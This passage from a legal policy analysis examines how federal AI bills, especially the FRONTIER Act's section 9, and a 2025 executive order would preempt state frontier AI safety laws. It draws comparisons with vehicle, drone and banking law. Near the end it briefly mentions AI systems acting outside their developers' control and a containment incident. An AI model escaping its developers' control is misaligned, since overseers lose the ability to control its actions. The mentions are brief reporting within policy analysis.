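The order also asked two agencies to look for authority to preempt state laws in statutes they already administer. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had 90 days from the Commerce list to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. If valid, such a standard would threaten SB 53 and laws modeled on it more than any lawsuit, because courts would then have a federal rule to compare with the state's.

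The FCC's authority to block state AI laws is doubtful. Congress gave it power over communication by wire and radio, which does not obviously include training a model. The 1986 decision confining agencies to the powers Congress grants them was a case against the FCC. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington applied the same principle to broadband. The FCC had stopped most of its regulation of broadband and tried to keep states from regulating it instead. The court held that the agency could not impose a blanket ban on state rules in an area it had no power to regulate itself, and California's net neutrality law later took effect. Since 2024, courts have also had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading.

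Supporters of an FCC rule can answer that people reach most AI models over communications networks, and that a disclosure duty would be lighter than the net neutrality rules. But the first argument is too broad, because the FCC could use it to regulate almost any business with a website.

The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, the narrower task of issuing a policy statement on when federal law preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output. A state law that required companies to deceive customers would conflict with the federal ban on deception, but it is less clear that any state has passed one. A lender that adjusts a model to reduce racial disparities in loan approvals has changed its decisions, but it has not necessarily lied to anyone. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not regulate what a model tells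 its users.

In July the administration published a proposal against state laws that it considers ideological. It singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Colorado had repealed that ban two months earlier.

The order also asked the President's advisers to draft legislation, and the White House released a national legislative framework in March 2026. Congress now has several bills to consider, including the FRONTIER Act. A statute would remove most of the obstacles the agencies face in preempting state law.

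### The order and NHTSA's preambles

The order in some ways resembles the preemption claims that NHTSA put in its preambles. In both cases the executive branch announced, without a new statute, that state law obstructed a national policy, and hoped that others would act on the announcement. The FTC's policy statement would be the closest match to those preambles. Under *Wyeth v. Levine*, a court would give the statement only as much weight as its reasoning deserved, and would notice that the FTC had not previously treated state AI laws as a danger to its work.

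NHTSA had a stronger legal position because Congress had given it a preemption clause and its preambles accompanied engineering rules. A carmaker could cite the roof strength requirement and argue that a stricter verdict would interfere with it. An AI developer relying on the order has no federal requirement to cite.

The order puts more political pressure on states than a preamble did. A preamble had no effect until a company raised it as a defense, often years after an injury, and it gave state legislatures little reason to change their plans. The task force can sue as soon as a state passes a law, and governors know about the funding threat before they sign a bill. States also cannot complain, as they could in *Wyeth*, that the federal position took them by surprise.

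The pressure has not stopped the frontier laws so far. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois added its audit requirement seven months later. Illinois also applied the argument for uniformity to its own cities. SB 315 reserves frontier AI regulation to the state, so Chicago cannot write a stricter rule.

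## The 2026 federal AI safety bills read against the earlier cases

President Trump's order called on Congress to pass a national standard, and by November 2026 members of both chambers had proposed several. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the main proposals would put federal duties on AI developers, so even the strict reading of *Murphy v. NCAA* probably would not block them. They differ in how much state law they would preempt. The most developed, the FRONTIER Act, has a preemption clause with gaps like those that led to decades of litigation over cars.

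### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, Obernolte had supported the moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded her to join him.

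The draft borrows much of its federal scheme from SB 53, in places almost word for word. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire independent verification organizations, private bodies that would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license these verifiers. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently receives $15 million. State attorneys general could receive the companies' reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

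In exchange, states would lose power over model development for three years. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a clause under which no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of an AI model. Development covered what a developer does to a model before deployment, such as setting training objectives, training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The draft preserved general laws, common-law remedies and laws on what happens after deployment.

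The sponsors named some of the laws they wanted to displace. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, lists a California statute that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. It says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the clause may preempt all three.

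Bullock, a legal researcher, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI but opposed it as written because of this clause. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no precedent for its scope. He thought it would be reasonable for states to give up their rules on audits, transparency and incident reports in return for strong federal rules on the same subjects, but he doubted that a court would read the clause so narrowly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a different objection, from a safety group that said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

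In 2018, five senators asked the sponsors of the AV START Act for an expiry date, but the sponsors never offered one. The draft made that concession with its three-year limit.

### The FRONTIER Act

The two sponsors introduced a shorter bill in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and lists five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the ones below it:

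| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains, or starts training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an annual audit; register with the Commerce Department |
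| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

An auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, as in Illinois, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The bill defines good enough as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws requires that judgment.

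A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and write the rules. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. The bill would make this the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model on those grounds. The administration had already taken a different route on June 12, when, as Bullock recounts, it used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone.

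State attorneys general would keep the enforcement role they had in the June draft. They could opt in to receive incident reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But a state could not sue while the U.S. Attorney General had a case pending over the same violation, and a federal suit would stop a state case already under way. A federal settlement could therefore end a state's case on terms the state disliked.

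### The Senate draft and the November proposals

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill, and the version reported in September would go further than the House bill in both regulating developers and overriding state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published any text, so people outside the talks could not tell which laws it would affect.

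The negotiators are Ted Cruz, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and John Thune, who led the AV START Act and is now the Senate majority leader. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, has her own framework. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it preempted state law.

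On November 19, two House proposals took the opposite approach and would let states keep stricter laws. They were Trahan's proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act and an outline of the SAFE AI Act from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Much like the FRONTIER Act, it would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency authority over dangerous models. Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Her support matters because preemption has mostly been a Republican cause in Congress, though Republican governors have opposed it. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text.

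Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He also wanted to add language on keeping models contained, following an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. On September 17, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Like the AV bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January. Its wording will probably still matter after that, because the November revisions started from it and sponsors usually reuse their drafts.

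### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 9 bars states and cities from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subject areas:

- **Transparency:** what a developer must disclose, to a state or to the public, about its handling of catastrophic risk, its tests for that risk, or features of a model that bear on it.
- **Auditing and verification:** outside checks on a developer's work on catastrophic risk, including any requirement to obtain a certificate, registration or other approval before training or releasing a model.
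- **Incident reporting:** reports to any government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office says the sponsors matched the scope of preemption to what the federal scheme would do, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. This is close to the one-to-one trade Bullock described. California's laws on training data and watermarks, which the June draft would have preempted, would probably survive because neither is about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the change addressed the central concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that now supports the bill.

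The July bill also dropped the three-year limit, so the narrower preemption would be permanent unless Congress repealed it. The change may still favor the states, because a permanent ban on three kinds of state rule leaves them more power than a temporary ban on all state laws about development, especially as Congress often extends temporary provisions. But dropping the limit removes the pressure on Congress to return to the subject, and the sponsors had said in June that the limit was meant to create that pressure.

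Incident reporting is the broadest of the three subjects. The transparency and auditing provisions refer repeatedly to catastrophic risk, which the bill ties to frontier models, but the incident provision begins with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and gives the failure of a safety measure as one example. The clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, not just frontier developers. Suppose a state required the maker of a small medical chatbot to report cases in which it recommended a dangerous dose. The maker could argue that section 9 voided the requirement, even though it would not have to file a federal report instead. The state would reply that the provision's heading refers to frontier AI and that its other examples are far more serious. The sponsors could prevent this dispute by adding "catastrophic".

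The thresholds create a similar gap. The state laws put their heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the federal bill bases its thresholds mainly on spending. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI development in three years would have to publish a safety framework under California law but not under the federal bill. If section 9 voided California's rule, the company would have no duty to publish one. The Under Secretary could raise the federal thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so rulemaking could only widen this gap.

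Four kinds of state law would remain:

1. Generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers.
2. Laws on how people and businesses use or deploy AI, including consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy laws, as long as they put no substantive obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release.
3. Laws protecting minors from harm caused by the use of AI.
4. Rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

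Only the exception for laws on use and deployment has a condition. A state could apparently require a developer to change a model's training to protect children, but it could not use that exception to require the same change to protect adults with depression.

The three subjects also leave out direct safety rules. A ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York dropped from the RAISE Act, is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, so section 9 as written would not preempt it. Congress would bar states from requiring documents about safety but still let them regulate safety directly. State whistleblower protections would survive for the same reason, which matters because the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

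A developer facing a state ban on release would have to argue implied preemption. It could say that Congress gave the Secretary of Commerce a careful procedure for stopping dangerous models, with deadlines and hearings, and that fifty state versions would undermine it. That argument is respectable, but the procedure is exclusive only among federal officials. Congress would have considered who else might restrict a model without barring the states from doing so.

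### Preemption before federal duties begin

The truckmakers lost *Freightliner v. Myrick* because the vehicle safety statute preempts state law only while a federal standard is "in effect". Section 9 has no such condition and would apply from the day the bill became law, while most of the federal duties would start later.

If the President signed the bill on April 1, 2027, states would immediately lose the power to enforce the laws that section 9 covers. The Under Secretary would have 180 days, until September 28, to set up incident reporting and issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would not have to publish a federal framework until April 1, 2028. If section 9 reaches SB 53, a company could weaken its published framework in the summer of 2027 without breaking any law on frameworks. California also could not require a company to report a theft of its model weights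 in May 2027, and the company might have no federal channel for reporting it.

This gap is less serious than the one in the AV bills. Most of the duties in those bills depended on standards that NHTSA might never have finished. The FRONTIER Act puts the main duties in the statute, so a large developer would owe a framework after a year even if the Under Secretary missed every deadline. Verification is the exception, because very large developers would have to retain a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. If nobody obtained a license, because no applicants qualified or the Commerce Department had little interest, there would be no verification and states could not require their own. The only remaining check would be the annual compliance audit.

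If a court then struck down the federal licensing rules, as one did with the truck braking standard in 1978, state power would return under the 1966 wording but not under section 9, whose ban covers a subject and does not depend on any rule. Congress could fix both problems with one sentence saying that each part of the ban takes effect only when the matching federal duty does, and lapses if that duty lapses. The railroad safety statute has worked roughly this way for decades.

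### Laws already in force

Section 9 bars "new" obligations, which could mean obligations that states create after the bill becomes law. SB 53, the RAISE Act, and most or all of SB 315 would then survive, and a frontier developer would have to obey them as well as the federal statute. "New" could also mean additional to what the federal statute requires, in which case all three laws would be preempted wherever they went beyond it.

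The sponsors clearly intend the second meaning, since their summary names the three laws as targets. The ban on "enforcing" laws as well as "adopting" them also supports this meaning, but less strongly, because "enforcing" could refer only to laws adopted in violation of the ban. A court would also hesitate to read the preemption clause as leaving its main targets untouched.

States still have a real argument from the wording. The June draft said that no state could "continue in effect" a covered law, a phrase that also appears in the vehicle safety statute and plainly reached existing laws. The July bill dropped that phrase and added "new". California could argue that the change was part of the compromise, and that the Supreme Court told judges in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* to rely on the plain wording of an express clause. A summary from one sponsor's office is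 weak evidence against the enacted text. The sponsors' reading seems slightly more likely to win, but companies would have to operate for years without knowing which reading is right.

If "new" means additional, a state could still enforce a law that matched the federal duties, as it can with vehicle standards. But it is not obvious which state laws would match. California allows 15 days to report an incident that poses no immediate danger, and the federal bill allows 72 hours. A company that met the federal deadline could easily send California a copy of its report, but a duty to report to a second government is arguably new.

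### Damages suits and the verifiers' immunity

The June draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, which its sponsors said included product liability claims. The July bill has no such clause and nothing like the savings clause in the vehicle safety statute.

An injured person can therefore rely only on the exception for "generally applicable" laws. Section 9 bars any "other requirement" that puts new obligations on developers, and the Supreme Court usually reads "requirement" to include the duties behind damages suits. A developer could argue that a jury verdict requiring better tests for hacking ability is a rule about AI developers, even if it rests on general negligence law. But the exception also uses the words "other requirements", and everyone owes a duty of reasonable care, so a court would probably let the suit proceed despite section 9.

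The developer could then argue implied preemption, as Honda did in *Geier*. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a group of hospitals and 60 patients die. The developer had published its framework, passed its audit and received a favorable report from its licensed verifier. The families sue, arguing that a careful company would have delayed the release. The developer answers that Congress chose a standard weighing a model's benefits against its risks, and that a jury should not weigh them again.

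*Williamson* gives the families a good answer, because a cost-benefit judgment does not by itself turn a federal minimum into a maximum. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to write "minimum requirements" for frameworks, so the families could call the federal duty a floor. No agency would have approved the model, since the Under Secretary licenses verifiers. In *Durnell*, the EPA had approved the label that the jury found inadequate. The developer's position is closer to that of a carmaker, which certifies its own vehicles.

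The Senate draft could change that. If the government reviewed models and could block their release, a decision to let one proceed would begin to resemble the EPA's approval of a label, especially if it set conditions on what the developer could do. If officials chose not to use that power, the case would look more like *Sprietsma*, in which the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards did not preempt state tort claims. Injured people would need a savings clause more as federal review became stronger, and senators who want strict federal control could easily overlook this.

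The FRONTIER Act does expressly displace state tort law, but only for licensed verifiers. Section 5 makes a verifier immune from suit, under federal and state law, for losses caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's willful misconduct. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence in federal court, and cannot demand documents until the judge has had a chance to dismiss the case. A verifier that followed the bill's requirements and the Under Secretary's rules cannot be found to have committed willful misconduct.

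Compliance is a complete defense for the verifier, the opposite of the rule Congress wrote for carmakers in 1966. The families in the example could almost never recover from the verifier, even if it had been careless, and the hospitals could never recover their repair costs from it. Section 9 would not help either group, because its exceptions limit only that section.

Supporters can reasonably argue that without immunity nobody would take the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt a small testing firm. The bill also disciplines verifiers by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it passed turn out not to have been adequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Bullock worries that auditors who depend on AI companies for fees will compete to be lenient, and he thinks strong federal oversight could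 prevent this. The immunity makes that oversight much more important, because injured people could no longer hold a careless verifier liable.

Section 5 would also help anyone suing the developer. Because it would bar state lawsuits only against verifiers, a judge could infer that Congress knew how to bar such suits and meant to leave developers liable.

### Development and use

The June draft would have divided state and federal power at deployment. A release has a date, so this boundary is easier to locate than the one between a back yard and the airspace above it. But a rule about one side of the boundary can still control what happens on the other. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a state chatbot law. The exception for deployment probably protects the law if it governs how a company offers the chatbot to the public, but the law begins to regulate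 development if complying means retraining the model or testing it differently before release.

Newton's drone ordinance failed for a similar reason, since its consent rules effectively closed the airspace to drones. A court applying the June clause would have had to decide how much a law about chatbots affects training. Developers also keep changing models after release. If a state responded to complaints about the current version by regulating the next one, the developer would call that a rule about development.

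The July bill mostly avoids this problem by dividing power by subject, as the FAA did in 2023 when it declined to set a height below which cities control drones. A judge can usually tell whether a law requires a company to publish something about catastrophic risk without deciding when development ended. The division between development and use remains only in the exception for laws on use and deployment, where the condition about training and release would still cause disputes. Those disputes would matter less, because a state law outside the bill's three subjects needs no exception.

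State and federal subjects also overlap. A state might require developers to publish tests of whether their models write convincing scam emails, and call this consumer protection. A developer might call it disclosure about cyberattacks, which the bill includes in its definition of catastrophic risk. The state should win if the tests concern ordinary fraud, but would probably lose if it extended them to attacks on the power grid. Most cases should be easier than this one, and easier than deciding who governs a drone at 150 feet.

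### Three state laws under four federal wordings

The table applies four federal wordings to three state rules, as if Congress had written the vehicle clauses for AI models. The state rules are a duty to publish a safety framework, a negligence suit against a developer that met every federal requirement, and a law that requires chatbots to respond safely when a child mentions suicide. "Settled" marks a result that follows from a Supreme Court decision or unmistakable wording. "Likely" marks an inference that no court has tested.

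| State rule | 1966 vehicle statute | 2017 House AV bill | FRONTIER Act, July text | November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Settled: valid while no federal standard is in effect. Likely: valid afterwards too, since publishing is not an aspect of a model's performance | Likely: void at once unless identical to a federal standard | Settled: void if a state adopts it later and it goes beyond the federal duty. Likely, but close: existing laws also void | Likely: valid if at least as strict as the federal duty |
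| Negligence suit against a compliant developer | Settled: allowed, unless it defeats a deliberate federal choice | Likely: same, with an added savings clause | Likely: allowed as general law, with no savings clause to support it | Likely: allowed, but the final text needs a savings clause |
| Child-safety rule for chatbots | Settled: valid until a federal standard covers the same aspect of performance, then only if identical | Likely: void unless identical to a federal standard | Settled: section 9 does not bar it | Likely: valid |

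The 2017 wording is the harshest for states because it would void a chatbot law even if no federal agency had considered the subject. The July text is much more precise and protects the law most voters would notice. But on the framework duty, it is harsher than the 1966 statute, which would have left SB 53 in force until a federal standard replaced it.

The November column is the least certain because a floor is hard to draft when state rules differ from federal ones without being clearly stricter, as they often do. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit, for example, is nearly identical to the one Illinois will require. If a floor preserved both, a developer might have to pay for two audits of the same framework, which is the duplication that supporters of preemption complain about. The clauses in the Illinois and New York laws on designated federal rules already solve part of this problem. A federal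 floor could automatically treat compliance with a federal duty as compliance with the matching state duty, and let states enforce any requirements beyond it.

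## Uniform rules and state experiments: what the record shows

The FRONTIER Act would replace some state rules with a national one. Whether that is a good idea depends on how burdensome differing state rules are and on what the country would lose without them. Cars, drones and autonomous vehicles provide evidence on both questions, though less than either side tends to assume.

### The case for one rule

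One school of economics holds that each problem should go to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the effects of its own decisions. Fu and Phillips-Robins use this idea to explain why Congress centralized control over aviation and drugs. Companies in those markets spread large fixed costs over national sales, and a second rulebook adds to the costs without serving any local need. AI developers are in a similar position, since training a model is expensive, serving another customer is cheap, and one model can support many products. States therefore have a weaker claim to regulate training than to regulate, for example, how local lenders use software to judge mortgage applications.

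Inconsistent rules can also cause deaths. Congress created the FAA in 1958 after a series of fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft that followed separate flight rules. This is the best example, although the conflict was between military and civilian rules rather than between the rules of different states.

The cost of differing state rules on AI is harder to establish, and most of the published figures are forecasts for other kinds of law. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) collects several. California's economists expected the state's new privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions to cost businesses about $1 billion in the first year, assuming that a risk assessment would take a company 120 hours. Rinehart, who thinks official estimates run low, asked three chatbots about the same task. Two estimated 400 to 580 hours and the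 third 90 to 250, so the true cost is very uncertain, and Rinehart calls all these estimates "heroic".

His closest comparison to the frontier laws is a Biden administration proposal that would have required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups thought that estimate was far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at up to $815,500 a year per company. Even that is less than 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which the state laws' heaviest duties begin. But if all fifty states imposed separate rules that each cost that much, a company of that size would pay about $41 million a year, or 8% of its revenue. The cost argument therefore depends almost entirely on how much the states' rules differ.

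So far the states' frontier AI laws differ little. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), advises developers to run one compliance programme for all three states and plan for the shortest deadlines. OpenAI has already written a single public framework around its regulatory obligations. *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes their support as a sign that neither expects compliance to be onerous.

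Small businesses have more reason to complain, because they are more likely to face the varied laws on hiring, lending and chatbots. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a survey in which 65% of small businesses were concerned about the costs of conflicting AI laws. The survey did not measure those costs. An app industry representative quoted by S&P Global concedes that the full economic impact "remains uncertain". The Mallinson study of AV laws did not measure the cost either.

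### Thierer on the failed AV bills

Adam Thierer and Kevin Frazier, policy analysts who favor light regulation, make a moral case for uniformity in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). They count more than 278,000 deaths on American roads from 2018 to 2024. They argue that Congress could have prevented some of them by passing the SELF DRIVE and AV START Acts and so bringing AVs to more places sooner. They do not blame the bills' opponents for all those deaths, but they say legislators rarely count the people who die because of delay, a toll they call an "invisible graveyard".

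Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so the claim that the bills would have saved lives starts from a sound premise. However, the bills could have saved lives only by putting more AVs on the road, and it is hard to see how they would have done that quickly. Arizona and Texas already let companies operate with few conditions, yet Waymo did not open fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix until October 2020, probably because the technology was not ready. The bills would also have raised the limit on FMVSS exemptions, but Waymo did not need exemptions because its cars had steering wheels.

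Thierer and Frazier also defend the bills as modest. They write that states would have kept regulating road safety mostly as before, because the bills covered only the design, construction and performance of AVs. This is in tension with their main claim, since bills that left states that much power would probably not have opened the cities that still keep robotaxis out.

The number of lives the bills could have saved by now is also small. AVs had driven about 145 million miles by January 2026. If the bills had multiplied that by ten, human drivers covering the same distance would have caused roughly 15 to 20 deaths, which is about the most the extra AVs could have prevented. The argument is stronger as a warning about the future. Larger fleets gather experience faster, and a delay of a few years could lead to many more deaths once AVs do a large share of the country's driving.

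From this history, Thierer and Frazier conclude that Congress should bar states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading AI models. Their argument about lives lost to delay would count against a state that held up useful models, as New York might have done if it had kept the ban on release in the RAISE Act. The argument is much weaker against the laws that states passed, because a company can publish a framework and report incidents without holding a model back. Thierer and Frazier also fear that China will move ahead by giving its companies more consistent laws, but they also report that China combines a national AV policy with local experiments.

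### Pierce's trade

Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, reaches a similar conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *One in, 50 Out*. He argues that states will regulate AI and AVs if the federal government does not, whatever the President wants. Trump had ordered agencies to eliminate ten rules for every new one, but Pierce responds that agencies "cannot preempt state rules by doing nothing". Because one reasonable federal rule could replace as many as fifty state rules, he argues, a President who wants less regulation should have agencies issue some federal rules.

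Pierce admits that agencies would struggle. They have lost many staff, they would have to answer a very large number of public comments, and it is hard to name one with the power to write comprehensive AI rules. He suggests a statute instead, modeled on the 2016 amendment of the Toxic Substances Control Act, in which chemical companies accepted stricter federal regulation in return for relief from inconsistent state rules.

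Pierce's legal point has held up well. The President's order of December 2025 voided no state laws, and the FRONTIER Act now offers roughly the trade he described. His count of fifty is too high for frontier AI, where a federal law would replace only a few state laws.

Federal delay is a more serious problem for Pierce's plan. Carmakers may not have to meet the automatic emergency braking standard until ten years after Congress ordered it. An industry that wants relief from state rules will not wait that long. It will ask Congress to preempt those rules first and let the agency write the federal rule later, which was the five senators' main objection to the AV START Act.

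### Powell's reply and the banking example

Domenic Powell, an administrative law fellow of the American Bar Association, answered Pierce in The Regulatory Review with *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism*. His main example is mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis. State regulators tried to stop abusive lending, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a rule that kept states from enforcing their consumer protection laws against those banks. Lisa Madigan, then attorney general of Illinois, later told the official inquiry that the OCC had been zealous in resisting the states and "lax in its efforts to protect consumers from the coming crisis."

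Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by limiting the OCC's power to preempt and providing that a state consumer finance law does not conflict with the act merely because it protects consumers more.

Powell's attribution of the spread of fraud to the absence of state enforcement is too simple. States could police the many subprime lenders that were not national banks throughout, and those lenders still made plenty of bad loans. The episode is better evidence that a federal agency, even one with long experience, can stop states from acting and then fail to act itself. The OCC had supervised banks since 1863.

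Vehicle law avoided the same failure, perhaps by luck. NHTSA failed for years to revive its truck braking rule, but the 1966 statute left states and juries free to act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Myrick*. State officials can also act faster than federal ones, as California's did with Cruise.

Some conservatives share Powell's concern. A commentary in The Daily Signal calls states "first responders to new risks" and argues that general laws and lawsuits, which mostly work after someone is harmed, cannot replace specific safety rules. It accepts that the country needs national AI standards but objects to freezing state laws before those standards exist.

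Powell also thinks people exaggerate the chaos of differing state rules. State bank supervisors examine companies jointly, attorneys general bring joint lawsuits, and the Uniform Law Commission writes model statutes. These efforts do not always succeed, and the commission worked on a drone statute but never adopted one. Frontier AI laws support Powell's argument better, because New York and Illinois mostly copied California's.

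### What states have learned

State experiments are useful only if someone compares the results, and few people have done so for AVs. Arizona and Texas collected no disengagement reports to compare with California's, and the Mallinson study did not compare crash rates. The federal drone pilot programme included only governments that had volunteered.

States have still corrected their own rules. Texas began requiring authorizations for driverless services after years of imposing few conditions, California loosened its ban on heavy driverless vehicles, and Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect. In each case, a legislature or agency acted without needing national agreement. Congress, by contrast, has hardly changed the vehicle safety statute's preemption clause since 1966.

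Powell argues, more subtly, that Congress can learn from state laws what voters want. He notes that Senator Blackburn abandoned the compromise on the AI moratorium partly because of a Tennessee law that protects artists' voices and likenesses. The Great American AI Act is a better example, since its sponsors took much of its scheme from SB 53. But that law had been in force for only five months, so they could have learned that its text was politically acceptable and not that it made anyone safer.

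The frontier laws are poor experiments in other ways. They are so alike that there is little to compare. This answers the complaint about a patchwork, but it weakens the argument that states should keep their power to regulate so that others can learn from their different approaches. Every large developer also falls under all three laws, so there is no group outside the laws to compare them with. From 2028, the Illinois audits will show whether auditors find violations, but not how often companies would have had accidents without audits.

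Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, also caution that neither state's law explains how officials should analyze the incident reports they receive. Both laws require state agencies to write expert reports on whether the rules need updating, but those reports will be useful only if the states hire people who understand the incidents.

### When Congress has preempted before

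Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, to see when Congress preempts state law. Congress typically replaced state rules with a federal one, with exceptions such as the ban on state taxes on internet access. It rarely barred states from regulating a whole subject. It tended to act once conflicting state laws had started to multiply but before they were deeply entrenched, when companies feared additional state laws more than a single federal rule.

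Food labeling followed this pattern. In the late 1980s many states considered their own labeling rules, and manufacturers asked Congress to override them. President George H. W. Bush's administration was skeptical, and state leaders feared weak federal rules. Congress settled the matter with strict federal rules that states could enforce but not change.

A single state's law can also prompt Congress to override it. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a statute that replaced it with a much weaker federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins think such a response makes sense only when the state is an outlier, its rule is seriously flawed, and the rule could become the national standard. Vermont met all three conditions. Most experts saw no extra risk in the food, and about half the states had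 similar measures pending.

In an article published in September 2025, weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the feared conflict over AI had not occurred and that Colorado was the only possible outlier. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and Connecticut has adopted a statute requiring frontier developers to give employees an anonymous way to report risks. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification (DLA Piper, 2026).

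These laws have multiplied without conflicting much, so only half of the timing condition holds. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in February that the worst fears about a flood of state laws had not come true for frontier rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, still describes a patchwork, while the firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes a de facto national standard. Both can be right, because state laws are fairly consistent for frontier models but vary widely for hiring software. Colorado has repealed the broad law that made it an outlier, but Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that New York was still pushing that approach this year.

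Conflict between state rules for frontier AI may now be closer. A Massachusetts proposal would make developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supports it and OpenAI and Google oppose it. In September Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new safety plans after alarm over AI systems acting outside their developers' control. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On November 18 the state announced its next steps toward mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California prescribed safety measures and Massachusetts prescribed different tests,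 developers would face the kind of conflict that has led Congress to act before.

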